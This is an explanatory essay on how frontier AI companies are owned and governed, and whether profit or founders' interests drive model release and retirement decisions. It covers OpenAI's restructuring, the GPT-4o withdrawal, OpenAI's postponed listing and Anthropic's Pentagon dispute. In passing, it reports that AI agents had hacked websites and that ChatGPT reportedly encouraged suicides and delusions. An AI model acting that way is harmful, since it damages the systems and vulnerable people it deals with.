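# Profit, Founders' Interests and Product Decisions at Frontier AI Companies

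## How frontier AI companies are owned, and what the allegation says

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, which power chatbots, coding assistants and software agents. The best known outside China are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; and xAI, which makes Grok and has belonged to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, since February 2026.

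All five companies work for profit. OpenAI and Anthropic also say their mission is to benefit humanity, and both have adopted unusual legal controls meant to protect that mission. At the other three, founders hold most of the votes. Critics allege that these companies decide which models to release, keep or withdraw more to increase profit or a founder's own fortune than to serve the public. OpenAI and Anthropic answer that their structures exist to reconcile commercial success with the mission. Judging these claims requires some knowledge of company law.

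### Boards, duties and conflicts

Shareholders own a corporation and normally elect its board of directors. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions. Directors owe the corporation and its shareholders a duty of care, to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, to act for the company and not for themselves. In an ordinary corporation, both duties have traditionally been tied to shareholders' financial interests. Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013), a law firm's introduction to the subject, describes a duty to maximise the value of the shareholders' stock. Courts give directors wide discretion over how to do that. For example, a board may keep a loss-making product if it believes that the customers' goodwill will be profitable in the long run.

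A director has a conflict of interest when a decision would bring that director a personal gain that other shareholders would not share. The usual remedy is recusal, which means the director takes no part in the discussion or vote. Alphabet provides a small example. Google keeps its corporate aircraft in a hangar at San Jose airport, and it licenses the space from a company owned in equal thirds by its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and its former chief executive, Eric Schmidt. Alphabet paid that company about $1.6 million from the beginning of 2025 to March 2026. Lawyers call such a deal a related-party transaction. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), sent to shareholders before their annual vote, describes a policy under which a committee of independent directors must approve or reject each such deal, and a member with a stake in the deal may not deliberate or vote. The committee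 compared market prices and found the hangar terms no worse than an outsider would have offered. Alphabet adds that none of the three men has a material interest in the deal. The sum is trivial for Alphabet, but the disclosure contains most of what an outsider would want to test a charge of self-dealing: the amount, the beneficiaries, a price comparison and the people who decided.

A controlling shareholder has enough votes to decide shareholder elections alone. A founder can have that many votes without owning most of the company, because many technology companies sell ordinary shares to the public and give founders a class of shares with more votes, ten per share at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had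 more than one class of shares. This structure has not obviously hurt outside investors. Lichtenberg cites figures by the finance professor Jay Ritter in which dual-class technology listings since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, though the reason may be that founders with the strongest companies could demand the most control.

A nonprofit has no owners. It can earn money and even own a business, but it must spend what it has on its stated purpose and may not pay out a surplus to insiders. State attorneys general enforce these rules because there are no shareholders to do it. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's commercial company, held interests in that company worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and made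 about $41 million in grants that year.

### The balancing duty and its enforcement

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC) under Delaware law, and OpenAI's commercial company has been one since a restructuring in October 2025. A PBC is a for-profit company that can raise capital and list on a stock exchange like any other, but its directors have a different duty. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires them to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in order to sell shares to the public, gives its chosen benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives that company's mission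 as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, benefits all of humanity.

The statute does not specify how much profit a board should forgo for how much public good, so a board that considered the public and then chose the profitable course appears to have balanced the two. Section 365 also protects directors by setting a low standard. They meet their duty if the decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would create one in an ordinary corporation. A founder on the board whose entire fortune is in the company's shares can therefore vote for the more profitable option and still count as disinterested.

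Suits over the balancing duty are rare, in good part because the statute limits who can bring them. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Users of a withdrawn model and people harmed by a model cannot sue on this ground because the directors owe them no duty under the statute, though they may have claims under other law, such as consumer protection. Ordinary corporations have no minimum holding for shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf, according to Open Casebook, an online collection of legal teaching texts.

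The 2% rule is a high barrier to suing OpenAI's directors. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) put the company's value at $852 billion, which makes the minimum holding about $17 billion. A listing would lower the minimum to $2 million, but Revell (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has ruled one out for 2026. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% and Microsoft roughly 27%, both far above the minimum. The Foundation has little reason to sue directors it can replace, and Microsoft profits from the returns that such a suit would challenge. Employees and investment funds could pool their shares to reach the minimum, but they also gain when the company earns more.

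Since Anthropic's shares began to trade on 19 November 2026, a modest pension fund has been able to meet the threshold for suing. It would still have to show that the directors' decision was uninformed, conflicted or beyond all reason, and it would have little information to work with. A PBC must report on its public benefit only every two years, by standards its own board has chosen, and only to its shareholders unless its charter or bylaws require publication. Even if the suit succeeded, the directors might owe no damages. Unless the charter provides otherwise, failing to balance the interests of shareholders and the public does not, absent a conflict of interest, count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules that let a company shield its directors from damages. In practice, the PBC form allows directors to put the public ahead of shareholders but does very little to make them do so.

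### Who controls the five companies

Because lawsuits offer so little, most of the practical power lies with whoever can choose and remove the directors. That is not always whoever holds the most votes. At Anthropic, a trust picks four of the seven directors, while the founders decide general shareholder votes (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) lists Mark Zuckerberg alone as holding a majority of the votes. SpaceX's *S-1/A#2* estimates that Musk has a majority there too. He also controls most of the votes carried by SpaceX's ten-vote Class B shares, which elect a majority of the board on their own under the terms in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

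| Company | Legal form | Who elects the board | Who holds most votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC under a nonprofit; unlisted | The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director (OpenAI) | No single holder. Equity in October 2025: Microsoft about 27%, Foundation 26%, employees and other investors 47% |
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC; listed | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors, shareholders the other three (Stokel-Walker) | The seven co-founders' company, with 50.1% of the general vote through the Class F share (Anthropic) |
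| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary Delaware corporation; listed | Alphabet's shareholders | Page 27.4% and Brin 25.3% in April 2026 (Alphabet) |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation; listed | Shareholders, every year | Zuckerberg, 60.8% in April 2026 (Meta) |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary Texas corporation | Class B shareholders elect a majority, all shareholders the rest (SpaceX) | Musk, about 82.4% by the June 2026 estimate for after the share sale (SpaceX) |

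Page and Brin together hold 52.7% of the votes at Alphabet, though neither has a majority alone. The OpenAI Foundation chooses OpenAI's whole board, although it owns about a quarter of the equity.

The balancing duty binds only the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the directors of Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX do not breach it if they put profit ahead of the public. One can still hold all five companies to the same moral standard and ask whether the public was worse off in each case. But only OpenAI and Anthropic can be accused of breaking a commitment written into their legal form.

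### What it means for a model to be available

Many of the disputed decisions concern access to a model, which comes in several kinds. With app access, a person uses the model through the company's website or phone app, free or for a monthly fee, and the company chooses which models to offer there. With API (application programming interface) access, a developer's software sends requests to the model on the company's servers, and the developer usually pays by the amount of text the model reads and writes. A company can retire a model in its app but keep it in the API, so a user may be right that the model is gone from the app while the company is right that it is still available.

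The company pays to serve a model through both the app and the API, mainly for computing hardware that could be running something else. A company can also publish a model's weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that training sets and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model. The company does not pay for that use, but it cannot take the copies back, even if the model later proves dangerous.

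The cost of serving an old model can explain why a company ends app or API access to it, but not why the company declines to publish the weights. The more likely reasons for that are the risk of misuse and the advantage rivals would gain. A company that does publish weights may do so for commercial reasons rather than public benefit. In a proposal for Meta's 2026 shareholder meeting, the National Legal and Policy Center described Meta's main models as "somewhat open source" and argued that the company uses them to earn more from its social media business instead of selling them directly.

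### The claims inside the allegation

The allegation against frontier AI companies combines three claims that need different evidence. The profit claim is that decisions favour company profit, which benefits all shareholders, over the public. The personal-gain claim is that decisions favour one founder's or executive's own wealth or power, possibly at the company's expense. The safeguards claim is that the boards, trusts, committees and legal duties that should prevent both do not work.

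Suppose a company spends $40 million a year to serve an old model and earns $30 million a year from it. Some users depend on the model and have no good substitute, but the board retires it to save the $10 million. If the board gave those users too little weight, the decision fits the profit claim. It does not fit the personal-gain claim, because the founder, who owns a tenth of the shares, benefits by a tenth of the saving, the same amount per share as every other shareholder.

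Suppose instead that the company keeps the model and pays $6 million above the market price to rent hardware for it from a supplier that the founder half owns. Taxes aside, the founder gains $3 million through the supplier and loses $600,000 through shares in the company. The other shareholders lose $5.4 million, and users notice no difference. This case fits the personal-gain claim but not the profit claim.

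The personal-gain claim and the profit claim need different evidence. Founders of these companies mostly hold large stakes, so almost any profitable decision makes them richer, and this does not show that personal gain was the motive. Establishing the personal-gain claim requires evidence of a benefit that other shareholders did not receive, such as a side business or more personal control, and some sign that it influenced the decision. The profit claim requires records of what the model cost and earned, what the board knew about the people who relied on it, and which alternatives the board rejected. Profitability alone does not establish the profit claim either, since a profitable decision can also serve the public.

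The safeguards claim could be true even if every decision so far had been good, and it is hard to test. Stokel-Walker distinguishes the legal right to intervene from its actual use. If a committee has never blocked a model's release, it may have had no reason to, or it may have been unwilling, and outsiders can seldom tell which. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when the law requires it to disclose so little.

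## The view that profit and personal gain shape the decisions

The most developed version of the allegation is based on charity law and concerns OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015 and raised $130.5 million from donors as one. In early 2025, it was planning a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control over its business. A coalition of law professors, economists, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan and explained why in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025).

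### Assets held for a public purpose

The purpose clause in OpenAI's articles of incorporation states its mission and rules out "the private gain of any person". Under Delaware case law, the people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect the charity's assets. The coalition considers control of a leading AI company to be the nonprofit's most valuable asset and says no sum of money could replace it. It compares the plan to a nuclear safety nonprofit selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other charitable work.

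On this view, investors' interests will sometimes diverge from the public's, and the company will then put investors first unless its mission has firm legal priority. OpenAI once reasoned similarly. When it set up a company to raise capital in 2019, it kept that company under the nonprofit's control, capped investors' returns, and barred directors with a financial stake from voting where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The 2025 plan would have left only the balancing duty, enforceable by shareholders who stand to gain if the company favours profit.

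The purpose clause and the duty to protect charitable assets are well established, but neither forbids anyone to profit. The coalition itself defended the 2019 structure, in which investors and employees could earn large returns, and it accepts that a commercial company could in principle build artificial general intelligence responsibly. Its objection is about which interest comes first. The claim about pressure is empirical, and as evidence the coalition cites reports that OpenAI rushed safety tests to meet a release date and broke a promise to give a safety team 20% of its computing power. Both events happened while the nonprofit had full legal control. If the reports are right, they support the claim that commercial pressure was strong, but they also show that the mission's legal priority did not restrain it.

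In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Not For Private Gain (2025) replied that the power to elect directors would not be enough. A director who put profit first might be doing what the balancing duty required. The nonprofit could dismiss that director, but a successor in the same circumstances would owe the same duty and might have to make the same choice. This argument overstates how tightly the duty binds directors, since a nonprofit could appoint people inclined to use their discretion for the public. Whether it would depends on who sits on the nonprofit's board.

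The attorneys general eventually obtained, among other terms, a rule that directors consider only the mission in safety and security decisions. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (November 2025), the coalition Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the first plan but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". Directors may still weigh the mission against profit on other matters, such as lobbying. Nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. Retiring a model to save money would presumably be one of those other matters, though OpenAI has not explained publicly what it treats as a safety and security decision (Not For Private Gain, 2026).

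The coalition also objects to a warrant that gives the Foundation extra shares only if the company's shares rise at least tenfold in value within 15 years. It fears that the warrant will lead the Foundation to favour speed where caution would serve the public better. A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of about 16.6% a year. If the shares gained no value for two years, they would have to grow by about 19.4% a year over the remaining 13. Caution could therefore cost the Foundation the extra shares, but outsiders cannot tell how much it would lose, because OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant carries.

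Twelve former employees made a related objection in a brief they offered in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. NBC San Diego quotes them as saying that giving up the nonprofit's controlling role "would fundamentally violate its mission". According to The Decoder, they also argued that the nonprofit structure had been essential to attracting staff who cared about safety, and the former researcher Todor Markov accused Altman of misleading employees. Markov's accusation concerns dishonesty, not personal enrichment. The court declined to accept the brief because its factual assertions did not help with the legal questions then at issue. Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, reports that Markov later found the final terms better than he had expected. Page Hedley, a former employee who helped organise the coalition's letters, saw "silver linings" in the terms.

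The critics conceded more on money. Under the 2019 structure, all profit above the investors' caps would have gone to the nonprofit. The restructuring abolished the caps, and the Foundation received its 26% stake and the warrant. Before the deal closed, Luigi Zingales, a University of Chicago economist quoted by Obsolete, argued that a cap of 100 times the money invested hardly hinders fundraising, so the real aim must be to overrule the mandate to benefit humanity. That inference fails if investors disliked the structure for other reasons, and OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had stayed away because of the nonprofit's governance. The caps would also have mattered only if OpenAI had become spectacularly profitable, so the public's loss could be large or zero, depending on the company's future profits.

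Private parties gained at the charity's expense if its 26% stake was worth less than what it gave up. Aguilar and Bracy, writing for EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups, say in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that no independent appraiser confirmed the exchange as fair. *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), an earlier petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, went further, alleging that OpenAI had already allowed charitable assets "to be diverted for private profit". OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus and the law. If the charity received too little, the other shareholders in general would have benefited, so even a proven shortfall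 would support the profit claim more than the personal-gain claim.

### Control in name only

Robert Weissman, who helps lead the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, argues that OpenAI's nonprofit has no working control over the company. He told California's attorney general that "for-profit interests defeated non-profit considerations" in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and soon took him back (Insurance Journal, 2024). When the restructuring closed in October 2025, he called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because, he said, it had never visibly imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*). In Public Citizen's *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is 'Impermissible'*, he predicted that the nonprofit would do some good work but never pursue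 a strategy that hurt OpenAI's business. He wants the attorneys general to dissolve the nonprofit and give its wealth to new charities.

Weissman infers a lack of control from a lack of visible conflict, but this inference is weak because managers may avoid proposals they expect the board to reject. Some evidence of control has also appeared since. Not For Private Gain reports that the chair of the Safety and Security Committee testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. These requests contradict the claim that the nonprofit never acts, but they do not show that it would insist on something expensive. Weissman's prediction is the better test, because a single costly Foundation decision against the company's commercial interest would refute it.

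He also warns that the arrangement will entrench OpenAI's leaders, since he expects the Foundation to side with management and shield it from other shareholders. This claim concerns executives' power, so it is closer to personal gain than the coalition's main argument is. Public Citizen treats shareholder pressure as a check on management, but Not For Private Gain warns that shareholders, who can remove some directors by a two-thirds vote, could use that power against directors devoted to the mission. Which fear is better founded depends on whether the directors are loyal to management or to the mission.

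### The case of GPT-4o's users

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users campaigning under the name #keep4o argue that a company founded to benefit humanity took away something people relied on for work, study and help with disabilities. They say OpenAI promised them plenty of notice and then gave 15 days. Their *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) demands the model's return to ChatGPT, the release of its text-only weights, and a signed apology. OpenAI's notice (2026) says the company had restored the model once before, in 2025, because some subscribers needed more time to move their work elsewhere.

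The press release accuses OpenAI of making false promises "to secure Q4 holiday revenue while planning model liquidation". It says that Altman used people's reliance on the model "to secure millions in holiday revenue", and that the company was retiring its most human models "to mask its financial burn rate". All three statements allege a financial motive on the company's part. They present Altman as the person who made the promises, but don't claim that he made money himself. A separate petition, *We demand the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT‑4o*, is aimed at him personally, but its complaint is that he "betrayed the community that trusted him".

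The campaigners' survey of 604 people shows that some users relied heavily on GPT-4o, but it cannot show how common that was or how the model affected people who did not take part. OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity does not entitle any group of users to a particular model, and the computing power spent on them could serve others. The broken assurances are a more serious complaint, but calling them deception requires proof that OpenAI had already decided to retire the model when Altman said it had no plans to. The public statements are also consistent with OpenAI changing its mind over the winter. According to the press release, it is also telling that the retirement fell on the deadline a senator had set for OpenAI to answer questions about its finances. But OpenAI had already announced that it would retire another model, GPT-5, that day, which is a more ordinary explanation for the date.

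Profit also does not easily explain why a company would withdraw a product that people pay for. The campaigners threatened mass cancellations, which would have cost OpenAI revenue. They argue that OpenAI used promises to keep subscribers through the holidays, then withdrew the model to cut its costs. This explanation is coherent, but confirming it would require knowing when OpenAI made the decision, how much the model cost to serve and how many cancellations the company expected.

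Releasing the weights, as some users demand, would spare OpenAI the cost of serving the model. A user on OpenAI's forum, in a thread titled *GPT4o*, asks what harm there could be in releasing a model that the company considers out of date. An outdated model could still be misused or help rivals. OpenAI has certainly considered competition in its thinking about open models. In an email to the board in October 2022, which Willison (2026) reproduces from the evidence in Musk's lawsuit, Altman proposed releasing a small model partly because doing so "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The email supports the claim that profit shaped that decision, but the decision was to release a model rather than withhold one. Another petition, *Save GPT-4o*, cites as a precedent Anthropic's promise to preserve its retired models' weights, but keeping weights in storage does not give users access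 to them.

GPT-4o does have one connection to Altman's own investments. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes a miniature version of the model that OpenAI built for protein engineering with Retro Biosciences, a longevity start-up. An article carried by Lifeboat Foundation (2025) reports that Altman is Retro's biggest investor and that, according to OpenAI, no money changed hands. The collaboration may have benefited Retro, but it gives no reason to withdraw the full model from ChatGPT, because the specialised version could exist alongside it.

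### When profit and the public interest diverge

These complaints rest on a general theory that subscriptions, engagement and a coming share sale reward choices that users and the public would not make. Some algebra shows when this is true of retiring a model. Let C be the cost of serving the model, R the revenue the company would lose by withdrawing it, U the loss to users beyond what they pay, and H the harm the model does to users or others. A company that cares only about profit retires the model when C is greater than R. A board that gave everyone's interests equal weight would retire it when C + H is greater than R + U. In the earlier example, where C was $40 million and R was $30 million, the impartial board keeps the model if U exceeds H by more than $10 million.

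The theory therefore predicts that a company may retire a model people need, or keep a harmful one because people go on paying for it. Critics accuse OpenAI of both mistakes. The attorneys general wrote to its board in September 2025 after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and murderous delusions, while the #keep4o movement condemns the company for removing a model its users found warm and supportive. Either outcome can seem to confirm the theory, so it explains neither without estimates of all four quantities. The campaigners' survey is mainly evidence about U.

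Claims about investors' influence need similar care. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of the shares but still appoints every director, so an article from The Fletcher School confuses ownership with control when it argues that the nonprofit has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control. Investors also have influence because OpenAI needs their money, and a share sale increases that influence because buyers pay for expected growth. In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a listing, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). That was four months after GPT-4o left ChatGPT, but Altman had called a listing "the most likely path" in October 2025, so the prospect could have influenced the decision to remove the model. Showing that it did would require board papers or internal forecasts. Aguilar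 and Bracy also warn of the opposite danger, that new shareholders could lose money if OpenAI's charitable duties prevail. Their warning assumes that those duties have real force, which Weissman doubts.

*OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the restructuring, makes the most direct allegation of personal gain. It alleges "a pattern of self-dealing" between OpenAI and companies in which its executives and directors hold stakes. Proving this would require details like those Alphabet published about its hangar, especially a price comparison and an account of who made the decision. Even if proven, the allegation would concern OpenAI's choice of business partners, and separate evidence would be needed to show that personal gain also influenced which models to keep.

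## The view that revenue serves the mission

OpenAI and Anthropic maintain that profit and public benefit are compatible. Their leaders argue that a company can influence how powerful AI turns out only if it builds some of the most advanced systems itself. Building them costs far more than donors will give, and the investors who can pay for it expect a return. On this view, revenue is a means to the mission, provided that someone with duties beyond profit can refuse it when earning it would do harm.

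### Why the mission needs money

In its constitution for Claude, a document about the model's values and character, Anthropic describes its existence as "a calculated bet" (quoted in Lansing's *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, 2026). If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others. A spokesperson quoted in Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) says the company wants to start "a race to the top on safety". On this account, commercial success pays for the research and shows rivals that a careful company can prosper.

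This step is the most disputed. A careful company may improve its rivals' habits, but it also adds to the competition they face. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler was reporting opinion, and the companies' own claim is also hard to check, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without them.

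The claim about cost is much better supported. When OpenAI (2019) set up its capped-profit company, it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. Six years later, Altman put the need at hundreds of billions, and perhaps eventually trillions, in a letter published by OpenAI (2025). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter writer's close reading of the prospectus, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about 6,000 times the $130.5 million that donors gave OpenAI. Apart from governments, only investors and paying customers can supply that much.

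It is less clear what investors must receive in exchange. OpenAI had said that the nonprofit's governance deterred many of them. Yet The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025) cites Altman as saying that the Japanese investor SoftBank reaffirmed a commitment of up to $30 billion after OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*, he says that the compromise works well enough for investors to keep funding the company. This supports the view that a mission-bound body can keep control and still attract capital, and it weakens OpenAI's earlier case for ending that control. It does not show that investors would also have accepted a cap on their returns, because the same plan removed it.

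### Priority at OpenAI, balance at Anthropic

In 2019 OpenAI promised to put its mission ahead of its investors. Investors agreed that the company's duty to its charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors then received nothing. That July, co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI would let Microsoft commercialise some of its technology because licensing would fund the work on artificial general intelligence. If a licence was contrary to the mission, he said, "we won't do it".

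OpenAI once concentrated on research and "not commercial products". By 2025 the products had become part of the mission. In his letter, Altman calls providing ChatGPT one of the most direct ways of fulfilling the mission he can imagine. People usually benefit from things they choose to use, but if the company counts every sale as progress on the mission, it loses a way of noticing when sales don't serve the mission.

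In the letter, Altman also explains why OpenAI dropped the cap on returns. He wrote that a cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". But if competition makes enormous profits unlikely, investors should hardly mind a high cap. Later investors may have had more reason to object, since OpenAI had said in 2019 that it expected their caps to be lower. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* quotes the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which points out that Brockman had once said the caps would return "all but a fraction" of the money to the world.

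Anthropic's legal promise is more modest. In its prospectus, the company commits only to the balancing duty and says it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help ensure that it meets this duty responsibly. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it limited the trustees' exposure to its financial performance so that they could judge this balance independently. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, grows richer as OpenAI does. Its directors have wider powers of appointment than Anthropic's trustees, but the foundation has more to lose from a refusal that costs OpenAI money.

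Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's 2022 offer to buy Twitter to explain to Ortutay what a balancing duty can achieve. Musk bid so far above the company's estimated worth that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern.

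NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that on the day Anthropic listed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe and would not bend to business or political pressure. Mowshowitz finds the prospectus more guarded. He interprets it to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. This position is consistent with the argument for being at the frontier, because slowing down alone might let others take the lead. It also means that Anthropic has not promised investors it will slow down alone, which would be its largest sacrifice.

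### OpenAI's postponed listing

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes when benefiting the public is costly. A decision is good evidence that a company put its mission first only if the company expected to lose more from it than it would gain in reputation, recruitment or later sales.

On 11 September 2026, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not list its shares that year. "Given everything happening with safety", he said, this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Ma (2026) reports in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that AI agents had hacked websites, and that a researcher had just resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of irresponsibility. Altman also defended OpenAI's complicated structure, saying the company needed to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest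 of our business and our shareholders".

OpenAI gave up, for now, a listing that could have valued it at $1 trillion and raised a very large sum from public investors buying new shares. NPR reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its own listing two months later and another $26 billion in a private sale of shares.

There were also commercial reasons to wait. The New York Times had already reported in June, before the events of September, that OpenAI was leaning towards a listing in 2027. According to Ma, a top consideration then was the listing of SpaceX, whose shares had jumped and then tumbled. Markets were unsettled in June and still were in September, when renewed war with Iran had pushed up oil prices. Estrada (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 20% between June and July. A company growing that fast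 may get a better price for its shares by waiting.

Safety may have been the deciding reason for delaying the listing, but it can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI was already considering a delay. The cost was also limited, since OpenAI could keep raising money privately and list later. The decision is therefore weak evidence that the company would accept a permanent loss for its mission.

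Altman went further in an interview with Vanity Fair, saying that once OpenAI is listed, the mission will take priority over returns whenever they conflict, and that the company is ready to grow its revenue more slowly than it could. Asked what happens if OpenAI misses its profit targets and its share price drops, he replied, "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot, I don't know." The magazine published the interview on 5 October, but Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*, notes that it was recorded on 11 September, the day of the Fortune interview. The two statements therefore do not show that he held this position for weeks.

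The promise cost OpenAI nothing when Altman made it, since the company had no public share price to fall and Altman holds no direct equity. It could help the business by reassuring staff and customers, or by making it harder for future shareholders to complain that they weren't warned. It does give outsiders a standard to judge him by, but evidence that OpenAI had turned down a specific source of revenue would be much stronger support for the view that revenue serves the mission.

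### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's refusal to loosen its limits on military use is better evidence, because the company kept refusing after the government retaliated. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic rejected terms that allowed mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label for suppliers it considers a danger to national security.

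Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had violated its right to free speech by retaliating against it. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company put its federal business at risk, and the damage could extend beyond it. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and says customers may delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra contractual protection.

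A commercial reading is possible here too. Anthropic markets itself as the responsible AI company, and it recruited most of its early staff from people worried about AI's dangers. Giving way might have lost it employees and the trust of some customers. The dispute also did not stop investors from paying a record sum for its shares that November. But Anthropic could not have known in February how investors would react, and a company concerned only with its reputation could have looked for a quiet compromise once the penalties arrived. Warnings in a prospectus are weaker evidence of cost than they may appear, because companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits.

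The refusal was also narrow. Anthropic did not object to military work as such, and Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, writes that the Pentagon relied heavily on the company's technology in its war on Iran. The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will defend particular limits at a serious and uncertain cost, but not that it would fall behind its rivals for the sake of safety. Because Amodei himself opposed the Pentagon's demands, the episode also did not test whether the trust could restrain a chief executive who wanted to accept them.

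### Whether the argument rules anything out

Critics can accept every step of the companies' reasoning and still object that it would justify any profitable act. Extra revenue pays for more research, and a stronger model keeps the company at the frontier. If the future of humanity is at stake, even a slight gain in influence seems to outweigh the harm to any particular group of users. A company could use this reasoning to defend either retiring an old model to free money for the mission or keeping a harmful one because its subscribers fund the mission.

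The companies' record gives this objection some force. OpenAI gave up its profit cap while saying that its mission was unchanged. Altman cited safety as a reason not to list, whereas Amodei said that listing had put Anthropic in a stronger financial position and strengthened its resolve "to do the right thing". Both may be right about their own companies, but the argument evidently does not settle whether a listing helps or harms the mission. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company says it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. On the day Anthropic listed, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters to demand a ban on this practice, which is the step some safety advocates fear most.

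The best reply is that the argument has always applied only where someone can refuse revenue, so a company that relies on the argument must show that someone can. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, offers a practical test by asking who can make an AI company miss its revenue target. That person or body needs the authority to pause a release and enough money to sustain the delay, and managers who go ahead anyway must face consequences.

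Anthropic passes part of the test on authority. Its safety policy leaves the final decision on most releases to the chief executive and one other officer. But if the case for a release relies heavily on the claim that rivals' models already pose much of the risk, the board and the trust must both approve the company's risk report. This adds a check where the argument is easiest to abuse, since "others will do it anyway" can excuse almost anything. Sharma still asks who would ensure that the company obtains those approvals first, and how it would resolve a disagreement between management, the board and the trust. Fortune (2025) raised a similar doubt about whether OpenAI's nonprofit would have meaningful control over the company's daily business.

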